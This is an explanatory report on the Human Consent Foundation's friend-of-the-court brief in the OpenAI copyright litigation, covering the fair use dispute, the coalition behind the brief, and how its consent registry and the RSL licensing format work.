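# The Human Consent Foundation's Brief in the OpenAI Copyright Case

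## The OpenAI copyright case and the law it turns on

The Human Consent Foundation's brief is a friend-of-the-court filing in *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, a group of lawsuits in the federal court in Manhattan over the books and news articles that OpenAI copied to build ChatGPT. The Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the actor Cate Blanchett, filed the brief on 30 October 2026 with a coalition that includes Creative Artists Agency, a Hollywood talent agency. The coalition disputes the claim by OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that it is "impossible" to license works for AI training.

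Neither the Foundation nor the agency is suing anyone. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, lists the brief among the filings that declared no side, although press reports called it a challenge to OpenAI. The coalition said it advocated no outcome, but Hendrix adds that arguing for the workability of training licences favours the plaintiffs. This is because the difficulty of getting permission does not by itself entitle a company to copy a book. It matters only so far as it bears on fair use, a defence under which some copying needs no permission.

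### How the suits reached one judge

The Authors Guild, a professional organisation for published writers, sued OpenAI in September 2023, claiming that the company had used authors' books to train its large language models, the programs that produce text by predicting one word after another. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December over its articles. More suits followed, and in April 2025 the federal courts assigned a dozen of the cases to Judge Sidney Stein for pretrial work, an arrangement called multidistrict litigation. The cases remain separate, so the book authors and the news publishers have filed separate motions and make somewhat different complaints.

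The book plaintiffs are thirteen authors, including John Grisham, George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult, along with the Guild and some related companies. They hope to represent a much larger class of copyright holders, but the present motions concern only their own books (194 by the authors' count, 212 by OpenAI's). The news plaintiffs' claims involve far more works. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* lists these plaintiffs as the Times, the publishers of the New York Daily News and seven other papers, the technology publisher Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. OpenAI says the publishers' own experts trace only 6.3 million of their 10.8 million works to training.

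The dispute is about text and covers models from GPT-3, released in 2020, to GPT-4o mini, released in 2024. It does not cover OpenAI's image and video generators, even though the coalition that filed the brief is made up of actors, a director and a talent agency.

### Which copying is in dispute

The plaintiffs object to how OpenAI obtained some of the works it trained on. OpenAI (2026), in its motion in the book cases, acknowledges that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 partly on books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library. The Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) dates the first downloads to October and November 2018, a year after the US Trade Representative began listing the site as a notorious market for piracy. The plaintiffs say OpenAI deleted the files in the summer of 2022 because of legal concerns. OpenAI replies that none of the later models in the case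 trained on LibGen downloads, though they did use other websites and Common Crawl, a nonprofit's index of billions of web pages. The news publishers also object to Common Crawl, and they point to a collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles that OpenAI obtained under a licence for non-commercial linguistic education, research and technology development.

Training itself involves more copying, and the two sides describe the process in much the same way. OpenAI cuts the text into excerpts. The model is given the start of an excerpt and assigns probabilities to possible next words. In OpenAI's example, after "drink red wine with", it might give "chicken" 35% and "beef" 20%. Software compares the prediction with the real next word and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. This happens millions of times. The sides disagree about what the model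 keeps. OpenAI's lawyers say it keeps statistical patterns, rules of language and facts, which no one owns. The authors' lawyers say it also takes in syntax, word choice and other expression that copyright protects.

ChatGPT's outputs, the text it returns to users, almost never reproduce passages from the authors' books in ordinary use, though a determined person can extract some. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for such passages and found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim cases, all but two of them 32 words or shorter. The equivalent search for news articles found 24. The authors' expert tried to extract text with more than 5.3 million prompts, most of which supplied a passage from a book and told the model to continue it. The longest continuous passage this produced was 1,899 words of Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, about 0.6% of the novel.

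The coming ruling probably won't centre on outputs. OpenAI has asked Stein to decide on training in the book cases without resolving whether any particular output infringes. The news publishers are for now pressing their output claims against Microsoft alone, because a motion for sanctions against OpenAI is still pending. Stein has ruled on outputs before, but only on whether the complaints' allegations were sufficient. In one ruling, he held that certain summaries of news articles were not similar enough to the originals to infringe. In another, which Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) summarises, he found that the authors had adequately alleged actual copying behind ChatGPT's answers about their books.

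The parties also dispute whether downloading a pirated book is a separate act of copying that needs its own justification or just the first step of training. This dispute is less obvious but may matter more financially. The authors suing OpenAI rely on *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 California decision against another AI company. Judge William Alsup found that training on books was fair use, but held that pirating copies available for sale was infringement even if the copier then put them to a fair use. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. OpenAI relies on *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided in the same court that year, where Judge Vince Chhabria assessed the downloading in light of the training it served.

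Matthew Sag, a law professor, takes a middle position in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*. He thinks Alsup was wrong to treat the download as a separate use, but accepts that piracy could still count against OpenAI if it bypassed a real market for lawful copies. He considers it a question of fact whether buying and scanning millions of printed books was a reasonable alternative. If Stein follows Alsup, OpenAI could win on training and still owe a great deal for the downloads.

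### The four fair use factors

Section 107 of the Copyright Act sets out fair use and lists four factors for a court to weigh. The judge weighs them together rather than counting how many favor each side, so a party can win on two or three and still lose.

| Factor | What the judge considers | An illustration from this case |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Whether the copier did something new with the work, and whether it did so commercially | Authors wrote novels for people to read; OpenAI used them to teach software to predict words, and sells access to the software |
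| Nature of the work | Whether the work is creative or factual, published or unpublished | A fantasy novel gets stronger protection than the Colorado snow totals among the publishers' articles |
| Amount used | How much the copier took, judged against its purpose | OpenAI defends using entire books, and points out that ChatGPT shows users almost none of that text |
| Effect on the market | Whether the use harms the market for the work, or its value | The authors fear a flood of machine-written books; OpenAI's economist found no fall in their sales |

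Most of the fighting is over purpose and market effect.

When courts weigh the purpose of a use, they favour one that is "transformative", which roughly means that it serves a different end from the original and doesn't replace it. OpenAI's lawyers say learning the patterns of language is about as different from telling a story as a use can be, and both California judges called training on books highly transformative. The authors answer that OpenAI set out to compete with writers, and that those judges saw no evidence that Meta or Anthropic had done so. Their best public exhibit is a set of tweets by Tarun Gogineni, who led OpenAI's work on writing quality and wrote of having GPT models finish Martin's *A Song of Ice and Fire*. The tweets are embarrassing, but on their own they are weak evidence of what a general-purpose model is for. The internal documents that might prove more are heavily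 redacted.

The authors also argue that OpenAI didn't need their books, since it could have built a working model from other text. This is somewhat at odds with their claim that OpenAI prized books for their quality and should have paid for them. They answer that the books were useful mainly for making a machine that writes like an author. OpenAI's position has a similar tension, because it claims that it needed entire books in enormous quantity but that any one of them was worth almost nothing.

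The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind Stein, has called market effect "undoubtedly the single most important element" of fair use. The most obvious harm would be a reader getting the book from ChatGPT instead of buying it, but the output figures above make that hard to show. So the authors rely heavily on "market dilution", the idea that a model trained on novels can produce endless competing novels that take sales from the originals without copying any of their sentences. Chhabria thought this could defeat fair use given enough evidence. Alsup rejected the argument, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

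The sales evidence so far favours OpenAI. Its economist, Gregory Leonard, found no systematic decline in the authors' sales after OpenAI's products launched, and no significant difference between more than 100 of their books and a comparison group that OpenAI had not trained on. The authors' lawyers offer no sales analysis of their own and argue that the burden of proof is on the defendants and that a court may infer harm by logic. *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Albanese, 2026) reports that in October Stein struck a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human ones. OpenAI's lawyers had accused the study's author of hiding a funding conflict. The author denies it, but the plaintiffs did not oppose the motion to strike.

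But Leonard left out titles whose sales were too low for the method, so the study gives a court little evidence about the obscure authors a class action would bring in. If machine-written books hurt anyone, you would expect them to hurt those authors first, because people who buy Grisham or Martin want a book by that particular writer.

The Foundation's brief addresses the last kind of market harm, the lost licence fee. Under Second Circuit precedent, a court may count fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The authors suing OpenAI say a market in training licences already exists and that OpenAI's free copying undercuts it. OpenAI's lawyers call the argument circular, because a fair use needs no licence, and both California judges refused to count such fees. OpenAI's lawyers also argue that negotiating for any individual work would cost vastly more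 than the work contributes to a model, in which case there was never much of a market to harm.

### What the parties want from Judge Stein

Both sides have asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. A judge can grant it only if there is no genuine dispute over a material fact, meaning a fact that could change the result and on which a reasonable jury could find for the other side. Fair use mixes fact and law, but the Supreme Court treats the ultimate question as a legal one. So although the two sides disagree about nearly everything, each can insist that Stein has what he needs to rule without a trial.

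The authors ask Stein for five rulings. They want him to hold that they have shown infringement unless a defence applies, and that fair use does not excuse the pirate downloads, the training, or the distribution of book copies to others. They also want him to hold Microsoft liable for OpenAI's infringement, arguing that Microsoft could supervise the conduct and profited from it. OpenAI wants a ruling that all its copying of books for training, including the downloads, was fair use. It also argues that the authors never properly pleaded the distribution claim. Microsoft (2026) filed its own motion in the book cases.

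In the news cases, OpenAI seeks the same ruling on training and a similar one for Browse, the feature that lets ChatGPT look up web pages while answering. It also argues that publishers who had not yet told its browsing software to stay out had, in effect, given permission, and it wants Stein to throw out a claim that it stripped copyright notices from articles. The publishers seek liability at five stages of copying, from acquisition to outputs, though not for every article. The Times and the Daily News group limit their request to articles where 80% of the three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. The rest would go to a jury.

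The motions are dated 4 September 2026, although Albanese, writing on 3 November, placed them in October. On 23 October, the publishers filed a 76-page opposition, which PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises, and OpenAI filed its response to the publishers' motion.

### What an amicus brief can do

An amicus brief lets someone outside a lawsuit give the judge arguments or information, with the court's permission. The filer can describe an industry the parties know less well or warn about side effects of a ruling, but cannot add claims, call witnesses, demand a remedy or appeal. Judge Stein can accept a brief without agreeing with it, and he may ignore it. Factual claims in the brief also haven't been tested, as the parties' facts have, through the exchange of evidence and questioning of witnesses. If the Foundation tells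 Stein that licensing works, he can find that persuasive, but it isn't testimony.

Albanese counted 52 amicus briefs at the 30 October deadline, with 26 for the plaintiffs, 18 for the defendants and 8 neutral. The Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group that filed for the plaintiffs, claimed a majority for its side in Harfield's *Majority of 'In Re: OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation' Amicus Briefs* (2026), but Albanese's 26 of 52 is exactly half. OpenAI cited 20 briefs in its support, which Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) says include the Justice Department's filing. On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs, so Albanese's split covers slightly fewer briefs than are now before the judge.

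Most of the Foundation's natural allies did pick a side. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Writers Guilds and another talent agency, WME, filed in support of the plaintiffs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Library Association and Authors Alliance backed OpenAI and Microsoft.

Sag's brief formally supports neither party, but it defends training as highly transformative and calls clearing the rights to internet-scale training data "literally impossible". The Foundation's brief also supports neither party but takes the opposite view of licensing, so the neutral label doesn't show where a brief stands on that issue.

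### Where the case stands

The last scheduled round of briefs was due on 6 November, three weeks later than planned. On 24 November the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) announced that briefing on summary judgment in its case was complete and that the court would schedule a hearing before deciding. Stein's decision will be the first in the Second Circuit on whether training language models on copyrighted books and articles is fair use. Sag notes that it will also be the first anywhere on news publishers' claims.

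## Who filed the brief and what it says

The Human Consent Foundation launched on 12 May 2026 under the name RSL Media and filed the brief less than six months later. Its aim at launch was to let anyone state, in a form software can read, whether AI systems may use their work or identity.

### From RSL Media to the Human Consent Foundation

Blanchett is the best known of four co-founders. The others are chief executive Nikki Hexum, Doug Leeds and Eckart Walther, according to the launch announcement (RSL Media, 2026). *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026), a note on the launch by the law firm Venable, lists the same four.

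Nikki Hexum runs what the announcement calls a technology organisation, but her background is in entertainment. Global Data Innovation's *Nikki Hexum*, a short biography, describes more than two decades in film, music and visual effects, including many years working with the actor Val Kilmer and the producer Robert Evans. She also heads SKP, a music company that helps artists keep ownership of their master recordings. Leeds and Walther come from the internet industry. Leeds used to run Ask.com, and Walther co-created RSS, the format websites use to publish feeds of new articles.

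The old name came from Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a project Leeds and Walther already had under way. RSL is an open standard that a website can use to tell AI companies whether they may use its content and on what terms. Leeds and Walther lead the RSL Collective, a nonprofit that uses the standard to try to get online creators and publishers paid for AI uses of their work. RSL Media extended the same technical approach to people's faces and voices, and to fictional characters and trademarks.

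The organisation dropped the name RSL Media over the summer. It was still using that name on 23 June, when it opened a free public registry, which Dellinger (2026) described in *Cate Blanchett Launches 'Human Consent Registry' to Help Protect Your Likeness*. By 1 September, KASU's radio piece *Director Steven Soderbergh on AI, your rights and consent* (2026) was using the new name. The Human Consent Foundation explains the change on the front page of its website, *Protect Human Creativity*, writing that "we are not a licensing organization" and that the founders wanted the name to stop suggesting otherwise. What appears to be RSL Media's pre-launch website already stated that the standard "does not negotiate, license, or administer rights".

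The Foundation records a person's choice (allowed, allowed with terms, or prohibited) and leaves any bargaining to someone else. It took "licensing" out of its name and later went to court to argue that licensing works. The two are compatible, because a record of who permits what could make licences easier to arrange even if the record-keeper never sells one. But the Foundation can tell a judge only so much that is useful, because it knows about recording permission and, by its own account, doesn't negotiate. OpenAI's lawyers say the cost of negotiating is a large part of the problem.

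Creative Artists Agency (CAA), which filed the brief with the Foundation, negotiates professionally, but its experience is with clients who have an agent. Most people whose writing is on the web do not have one.

### Who is in the coalition

This account of the brief relies on press reports, not the full text. The reports give overlapping lists of names. According to Hendrix, three individuals joined the Foundation and CAA in the brief: Blanchett, the director Steven Soderbergh and the musician Nick Hexum (not to be confused with Nikki Hexum, the chief executive). *Cate Blanchett-Led Coalition Challenges OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Battle* (Ray, 2026) describes a coalition of Hollywood artists and organisations. *Hollywood backs NYT in AI copyright battle versus OpenAI, Microsoft* (Fischer, 2026) adds Anne Hathaway, Bette Midler and Madonna, who "voiced their support" for the Times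 in the brief.

People who join an amicus brief put its argument to the court as their own. Voicing support in one may mean only supplying a quotation or lending a name, and Fischer doesn't specify which the three stars did. Hendrix doesn't list them among those who joined. On this evidence, it would be a mistake to write that Madonna filed a brief against OpenAI.

Fischer also mentions several coalitions of musical artists, voice actors, writers and others, but doesn't name them. The Music Artists Coalition could be one, since it has supported the Foundation from the start, but none of these reports links it to the brief. The supporters on the Foundation's website include George Clooney, Viola Davis, Tom Hanks, Helen Mirren and Meryl Streep. They endorsed the organisation at its launch in May, which doesn't mean they endorse the legal argument it made in October.

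The coalition's members have different stakes in the case. The Foundation charges individuals nothing to register, so a ruling against OpenAI wouldn't bring it fees from them. But its registry would matter much more if AI companies needed permission to train. If training is fair use, a company can copy a book for that purpose without infringing copyright, even if the author has marked it "prohibited". Leeds and Walther have a further interest through the RSL Collective, which exists to get people paid.

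CAA's interest is easier to see because a talent agency earns a share of its clients' earnings. In the May announcement, its co-chairman, Kevin Huvane, praised the Foundation's standard for ensuring that clients receive "the credit and compensation they deserve". People without representation can join the registry directly, while those with an agent or guild can route requests through an approved pathway, according to a launch statement on the website of the Nelson Meers Foundation, an Australian philanthropic body. If AI companies needed permission to use a famous actor's work or voice, many would end up asking CAA for it.

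Blanchett has campaigned on two issues that the brief brings together. In March 2025, according to TheWrap's *High Anxiety*, she was one of more than 400 people who urged the White House to reject proposals from OpenAI and Google for looser copyright rules. The signers wanted AI companies to be required to negotiate licences with copyright holders. On 30 November 2026, a month after the brief, she joined more than 6,000 people in an open letter on deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of real people. Bryant (2026) reports in *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government* that the letter called on the government to crack down on them.

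The subject changed from works in the earlier letter to people in the later one. Most actors, including voice actors, probably have more reason to worry about their faces and voices than about the works they perform in, because the company that makes a film usually owns the copyright.

Directors of studio films are usually in the same position on copyright. Soderbergh's separate reason for being involved is that he wants AI companies to adopt the Foundation's standard, which he endorsed in May. He discussed the Foundation's work on public radio in September.

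Musicians and writers are closer to the subject of the lawsuit. The coalition's unidentified writers have the most direct interest because they produce the same kind of material as the plaintiffs. Song lyrics are also text, and songwriters often own at least part of the copyright. Ron Gubitz, who runs the Music Artists Coalition, complained in May that AI systems had taken in artists' voices, songs and likenesses "without permission, without credit and without compensation". A ruling about books and news articles wouldn't settle claims over films, recordings or voices, but lawyers in those disputes would certainly cite it.

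### The argument and where each step comes from

The coalition's case has four steps, and the press reports place only some of them in the brief.

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft claim that licensing works for AI training is "impossible" | The brief disputes this claim, as Ray reports |
| People can record their consent in a form that machines can read | The Foundation's website and press releases |
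| The creative industries already run on licences | Fischer's own remark about the creative groups' briefs |
| Difficulty is no excuse for not asking | Partly the brief, in Blanchett's words as Ray quotes them, and partly the Foundation's general position |

Hendrix's account adds only the brief's conclusion that training licences are workable. Nobody has reported that the brief uses the second and third steps to reach that conclusion, though they are natural ways to do so, and it would be surprising if a brief from the Foundation never mentioned machine-readable consent.

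Even modest evidence can damage the claim that licensing is "impossible", because every working arrangement between an AI company and a rightsholder counts against it. Fischer describes the companies' position more mildly, as an argument that a licensing system would be "too cumbersome". That is much harder to refute with examples, because a company can sign a hundred deals with large publishers and still maintain that it couldn't sensibly sign a million with individuals. If the coalition has answered only the stronger claim, the companies can fall back on the weaker one and lose very little.

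The Foundation argues for machine-readable consent on the grounds that AI companies fail to respect people's wishes partly because they can't tell what those wishes are. Nikki Hexum said at the launch, "AI can't respect rights it can't see". James Everingham, a former head of engineering at Instagram who co-wrote the standard, added that information about rights is scattered across contracts, databases and private systems. On this view, licensing seems impossible largely because this information is missing, and a common format and a public registry would supply it.

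This is a reasonable account of one obstacle, but it also gives OpenAI an argument. Everingham said that creators have been speaking in terms that AI platforms "cannot easily interpret or comply with". If that was still true in May 2026, it was presumably also true when OpenAI gathered the text for the models in this case, before the Foundation's registry existed. The registry's existence now is evidence that companies could ask in future, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI could have asked at the time.

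The registry is still relevant to the case, because likely future markets count too, but the coalition's best evidence is about where the market is going. A registry entry also isn't a licence. An entry marked "prohibited" rules out negotiation, and under one marked "allowed with terms", somebody still has to agree on the terms and pay.

Companies have long licensed music, television and film for distribution. Given this history, Fischer finds it notable that so many briefs oppose a broad exemption for AI. The comparison has some force as a reply to "impossible," because the creative industries handle complicated rights every day. But a television network licensing a film knows which film it wants and can usually find out who owns it, while a company copying billions of web pages often doesn't know what it is copying or who owns it.

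The last step in the argument is moral, and Blanchett expresses it best in the filing. She says that anyone who wants to use "my face, my voice or my image" must "ask me first". The line is effective because advertisers already go through a film star's agent to use her image, and Blanchett sees no reason for an AI company to be different. But she is talking about her likeness, while the case is about the copying of books and articles, and copyright doesn't treat a face as a work.

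The Foundation's own statements go further. In the June press release that AI Magazine carried, Nikki Hexum called consent "a human right", and Blanchett said that "your identity is your IP", meaning intellectual property. If consent is a human right, the inconvenience of asking hardly matters, and a company that couldn't ask would have to do without the material. The practical points about registries and existing licences would then be unnecessary to the moral case, though they would show that what morality requires is also feasible.

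Judge Stein must first decide whether OpenAI had a duty to ask permission. The moral argument that difficulty is no excuse for not asking assumes it did, so that argument can't help the plaintiffs much by itself. The claim that licences are workable can help them more, because it bears on market harm.

### Whose side the brief is on

Press accounts differ on whether the brief takes a side. Ray's headline in TheWrap describes the coalition as challenging OpenAI. Fischer, in Axios, counts the coalition's brief among several that side with the Times. Hendrix, in Tech Policy Press, lists it as declaring no side.

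All three can be accurate. Suppose a landlord tells a judge that a repair was impossible, and a plumber writes in to say that it could have been done. The plumber has challenged the landlord and helped the tenant, but hasn't asked the judge to rule for anyone. The landlord may have other defences, such as a lease that makes the tenant responsible for repairs, and the plumber needn't have an opinion about the lease. In the same way, the coalition can tell Stein that licensing works and leave him to decide whether OpenAI needed a licence. (Given the Foundation's interests, it is more like a plumber who hopes to get the job.)

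Fischer's description is the hardest to reconcile with the coalition's statement that it advocated no outcome. The article says the briefs all support the Times's argument that AI companies should not be allowed to train on publishers' material, which sounds like an outcome. Hathaway, Midler and Madonna may have backed the Times in their own words while the brief as a whole asked for nothing, or a short news item may have left out a distinction that mostly interests lawyers. Fischer is right about which side the argument helps, but anyone who calls it a brief "for the plaintiffs" should add that the filers did not describe it that way.

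The coalition is also not very neutral. The Foundation's website prominently displays a statement by the actor Emma Thompson that AI "is merely stealing from us all", which is close to the plaintiffs' view. Still, the Foundation can fairly say that it doesn't oppose AI training as such, since one of the three choices it offers people is to allow it.

Briefs that are neutral mostly in name are common in this case. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, cites a tally by Chamber of Progress, which filed on the defendants' side. It is fuller than Albanese's and lists 29 briefs for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and still only 8 for neither. The coalition addressed the licensing market, which more of the briefs discussed than any other issue.

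*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) is also neutral in name but strongly favors OpenAI. Sag argues under one heading that the plaintiffs "assert uncognizable and largely unsupported harms". But he also concedes that lawful access to the works may matter, while press reports of the Foundation's brief mention no comparable concession to OpenAI.

The reports don't explain why the coalition stayed neutral. Its view of licensing didn't require neutrality, since the rival agency WME also wants AI companies to license creative work rather than stop using it, and WME filed for the plaintiffs. The most likely reason is that the Foundation needs AI companies to check its registry, which achieves very little otherwise. Nikki Hexum has said she wants "responsible companies" to honour the choices people record there. It would be awkward to ask OpenAI to adopt the system while asking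 a judge to hold OpenAI liable.

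## How the Human Consent Standard works

The Foundation's system has two parts. The Human Consent Standard is a format for recording what AI systems may do with a person's identity or work, and the Human Consent Registry is the database where people verify their identity and store those choices. Developers are meant to look someone up before using their face or their novel. When the standard came out in May 2026, heise online's *Hollywood heavyweights support new rights standard for AI systems* noted that the specification was public but not yet final.

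### The launch in Brussels

Blanchett opened the registry that June in the library of the European Parliament. Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member who helped negotiate the EU's AI Act, hosted the event, and Soderbergh attended. Blanchett said the problem reached well beyond famous people, to anyone who had "simply lived some part of their life online", according to eNCA's *Hollywood powerhouses bring AI fight to Europe*.

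Henning reports in *Cate Blanchett launches AI ‘consent’ tool in Parliament* that the EU's AI Act requires companies to respect a person's request to keep creative work out of AI training. This made Brussels a sensible place to start. The European Commission has been leading talks between technology companies and copyright holders on how to communicate such requests technically, but they have made little progress. Henning thinks the registry could conceivably become one of the mechanisms for doing so.

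But it opened without the part that would do this. Only identity was available at launch, with the other three areas to follow "soon", according to RSL Media's press release, *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch* (2026).

| Area | What a person can cover | Status at the June launch |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, image, likeness, voice, movement and other personal attributes | Open |
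| Works | Songs, films, books, screenplays, art, photographs | Planned |
| Characters | Fictional characters, including their names, looks, voices and distinctive traits | Planned |
| Marks | Logos, trademarks, jewellery and fashion designs, other brand identifiers | Planned |

So a novelist who visited the registry on its first day could protect her face but not her novels. The Human Consent Foundation now invites visitors to its website to set permissions for "your identity and creative works". The same offer appeared in the May press release, before the registry existed, so it doesn't show that the works area has opened.

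### The website format behind it

The standard builds on Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which does a similar job for websites. Most sites have a small text file called robots.txt that lists which parts of the site crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, should leave alone. The file can do little more than allow or refuse access, and RSL lets the site add licensing terms. The RSL Collective (2025) announced version 1.0 that December, after working on it with companies including Yahoo and O'Reilly Media. The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) lists an editor from Ziff Davis, one of the publishers suing OpenAI.

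An RSL entry is written in XML, a notation that puts each piece of information inside a labelled tag. If a magazine wanted to keep its interviews out of AI training, the core of its entry would look like this:

```
<content url="/interviews/">
  <license>
    <prohibits type="usage">ai-train</prohibits>
  </license>
</content>
```

The first line identifies the part of the site, and the third forbids a particular use. The site's owner can choose differently for other uses, such as ordinary web search or letting a model draw on the site's pages while answering a question. The owner can limit permission to certain countries or kinds of user, such as schools, and can also ask for something in return, such as a fee for each visit by a crawler or just a credit with a link.

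A crawler usually finds the entry through a line in robots.txt that gives its address. Sites can also give the address in a page's code or in the information the server sends with the page. Where two rules overlap, the more specific one applies, so the magazine could exclude the interviews and permit training on everything else. If an entry both permits and prohibits the same use of the same material, the prohibition applies. Because terms can change, a developer can rely on an entry for at most 30 days before checking it again, unless the site sets a different period.

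This system works by web address, so a magazine can put the file on the site it controls. An actor can't add a line to the robots.txt of every site that carries her photograph, because there are thousands of them and she doesn't control them. The Foundation instead attaches the permission to the person. Its co-founder Eckart Walther told Roth (2026), in *George Clooney, Tom Hanks, and Meryl Streep back new ‘Human Consent Standard’*, that the new standard covers the work, identity, character or mark itself, "wherever it appears".

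The change also explains why the Foundation needs a registry. In *Written evidence (AIC0023)*, submitted to the UK Parliament, the RSL Collective presented it as a strength that RSL doesn't rely on "a single central authority". Whoever runs a website can set its terms by uploading a file, but uploading a file doesn't prove that someone is Meryl Streep, so somebody has to verify the person's identity.

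### Register, declare, encode, verify

The Foundation describes its system in four steps. The person takes the first two, the registry's software takes the third, and the AI company takes the last.

To register, a person creates an account and fills in a form. Dellinger found that the form asked for a name, a profession and identifying information, such as a website or social media account. At launch, registration was open to people in the United States and the European Union. Registering creates a Human Consent ID, a record that AI systems can look up. The launch release says that people verify their identity but doesn't specify what proof they must give. Dellinger also points out that people are handing a lot of personal data to a third party, which is awkward for a service meant to protect their identity.

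Next, the person chooses "allowed", "prohibited" or "allowed with terms". The last option permits the use only on certain conditions, such as payment, credit, limits on the use or a new request each time. For this to work, the entry has to tell a company whom to contact. Nikki Hexum described it at the launch as including "the safe way to reach me if you need to ask".

The registry then turns the choice into a signal that software can read. The Foundation's announcements are vague about what that signal contains. RSL Media's *About RSL*, on what appears to be the organisation's pre-launch website, is a little more specific about creative works. Each work was to have a digital ID listing the rights in it, its creator, what the creator allows or prohibits, and how to credit and pay them. RSL's tags show how software could express most of this, though the Foundation's entries may look different.

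The AI company is responsible for verifying declarations. Walther told Roth that an AI system can discover a declaration through a website's robots.txt file, as with RSL, and check it against the registry. That makes sense for an actor's own website, but if her photograph appears on someone else's, the company would have to know who she is before it could look her up.

Under RSL's rules, other groups can add their own kinds of information to an entry, but software should ignore any addition it doesn't recognise. If the Foundation's declarations are added this way, a crawler that already reads RSL could skip all of them and still comply with RSL.

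### An actor's entry

Suppose an actor who also narrates audiobooks doesn't want anyone to imitate her voice. She would let companies use her image if they paid and her agent approved. She has appeared in a dozen films but owns no rights in any of them.

She registers, verifies her identity and gives her agent as the contact. At this stage, a developer that intends to comply also needs to build the registry check into its systems, both where it gathers training data and where its product responds to users.

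She then marks her voice "prohibited" and her image "allowed with terms", assuming the registry lets her set them separately. Dellinger describes people choosing a single level of consent. If the registry works that way, she might have to mark her whole identity "allowed with terms" and use the terms to prohibit use of her voice. She declares nothing about the films, because they aren't hers.

Once the registry has encoded her choices, the developer's software should treat the voice entry as a no. It should also treat the image entry as a no until the agent agrees to terms, because "allowed with terms" means only that a company may ask for permission.

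The last step depends on what the developer wants to do. If a customer asks for a bedtime story in the actor's voice, the system looks up her name, finds the prohibition and refuses. If an advertiser wants a generated picture of her holding a coffee machine, the developer contacts her agent, agrees on a fee and limits, records the agreement, and only then makes the picture. Both cases are fairly easy because the customer has named her.

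Training a video model on one of her films is much harder. Her entry can't give permission to copy the film, so the developer has to look for the studio's entry or ask the studio. Even if the studio agrees, her voice is still on the soundtrack, and she has prohibited its use. A cautious developer would also ask her, remove her dialogue, or leave the film out, but the Foundation hasn't publicly explained which of these compliance requires.

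The closest answer is in RSL Media's *Frequently Asked Questions*, also from the apparent pre-launch site, which tells musicians that a record company such as Universal can license the recordings it owns but "cannot license your voice, likeness, identity". By that reasoning, the studio's permission doesn't cover the actor's voice. But she may have signed a contract that lets the studio license it, and Venable warns that companies with more bargaining power could make broad AI permissions a condition of work. If she signed one, the developer would find a prohibition in the registry while the studio held her signed consent, and the registry doesn't contain the contract that would explain the conflict.

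### Who uses it

The Foundation's website, its launch announcements and the press coverage of the launch do not give the number of people registered or name any AI developer that has agreed to check the registry. The website says AI systems and platforms "check the Human Consent Registry before using protected rights", but this describes how the system is meant to work. The June release said they "will be able to check".

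The only named sign-up is the rock band 311, whose singer, Nick Hexum, joined the court brief. In *Protect Human Creativity through RSL Media!*, the band says it reserved IDs for itself and for its members' likenesses. Scott Mann, co-chief executive of the film technology company Flawless, praised the registry in the June release but didn't say that Flawless would consult it.

RSL has a much larger following than the newer Human Consent Standard. Venable reports that it claims the support of more than 1,500 publishers, brands, technology companies and media organisations. That is good evidence that publishers want to state terms, but it doesn't show that AI developers follow them or that the same organisations support the Human Consent Standard.

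### Weak points and the Foundation's replies

The standard's most obvious weakness is that nothing compels a company to check the registry. The Next Web's *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool* (2026) makes this point, as does most of the launch coverage, and Venable adds that the standard gives nobody a new right to sue. The pre-launch FAQ had promised the estates of dead artists that AI systems "cannot ignore" their rules, but AI systems can ignore them.

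In Brussels, Blanchett conceded that the registry would not solve the problem immediately, but said that "every standard starts somewhere", according to Henning. She argued that it could later support binding laws by giving regulators evidence that a company had disregarded someone's wishes. Newman (2026) reports in *Actor Blanchett urges use of consent registry in EU* that the registry's records would carry timestamps, which would help show what a person had declared and when. Soderbergh called the registry a "persuasive mechanism", according to Creatives Unite's *Cate Blanchett Brings the Fight Against AI Cloning to The European Parliament* (2026).

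The evidence argument is the better of the two. A company that imitates an actor after she has publicly prohibited it can hardly claim it thought she wouldn't mind. But the record is useful only where some other law makes the imitation wrongful. It is also weak evidence about training, because an outsider usually can't see what a company trained its model on or whether it checked the registry first.

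The FAQ makes a bolder claim, "Standards come first. Laws follow", but its historical examples are weak support. One is SoundExchange, which collects royalties for digital radio in the United States, but Congress had created a right to those royalties in 1995, several years before SoundExchange existed. Another is Content ID, which YouTube introduced in 2007 to detect copyrighted material, under a copyright statute from 1998. In both cases the law gave companies a reason to cooperate with the system.

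Robots.txt would have been a better example. It began as a voluntary convention, and the large search engines mostly followed it. But they had little to lose by leaving out sites whose owners objected, and most owners wanted their sites to be found. An AI developer that respects every prohibition gives up material that a less scrupulous competitor will use.

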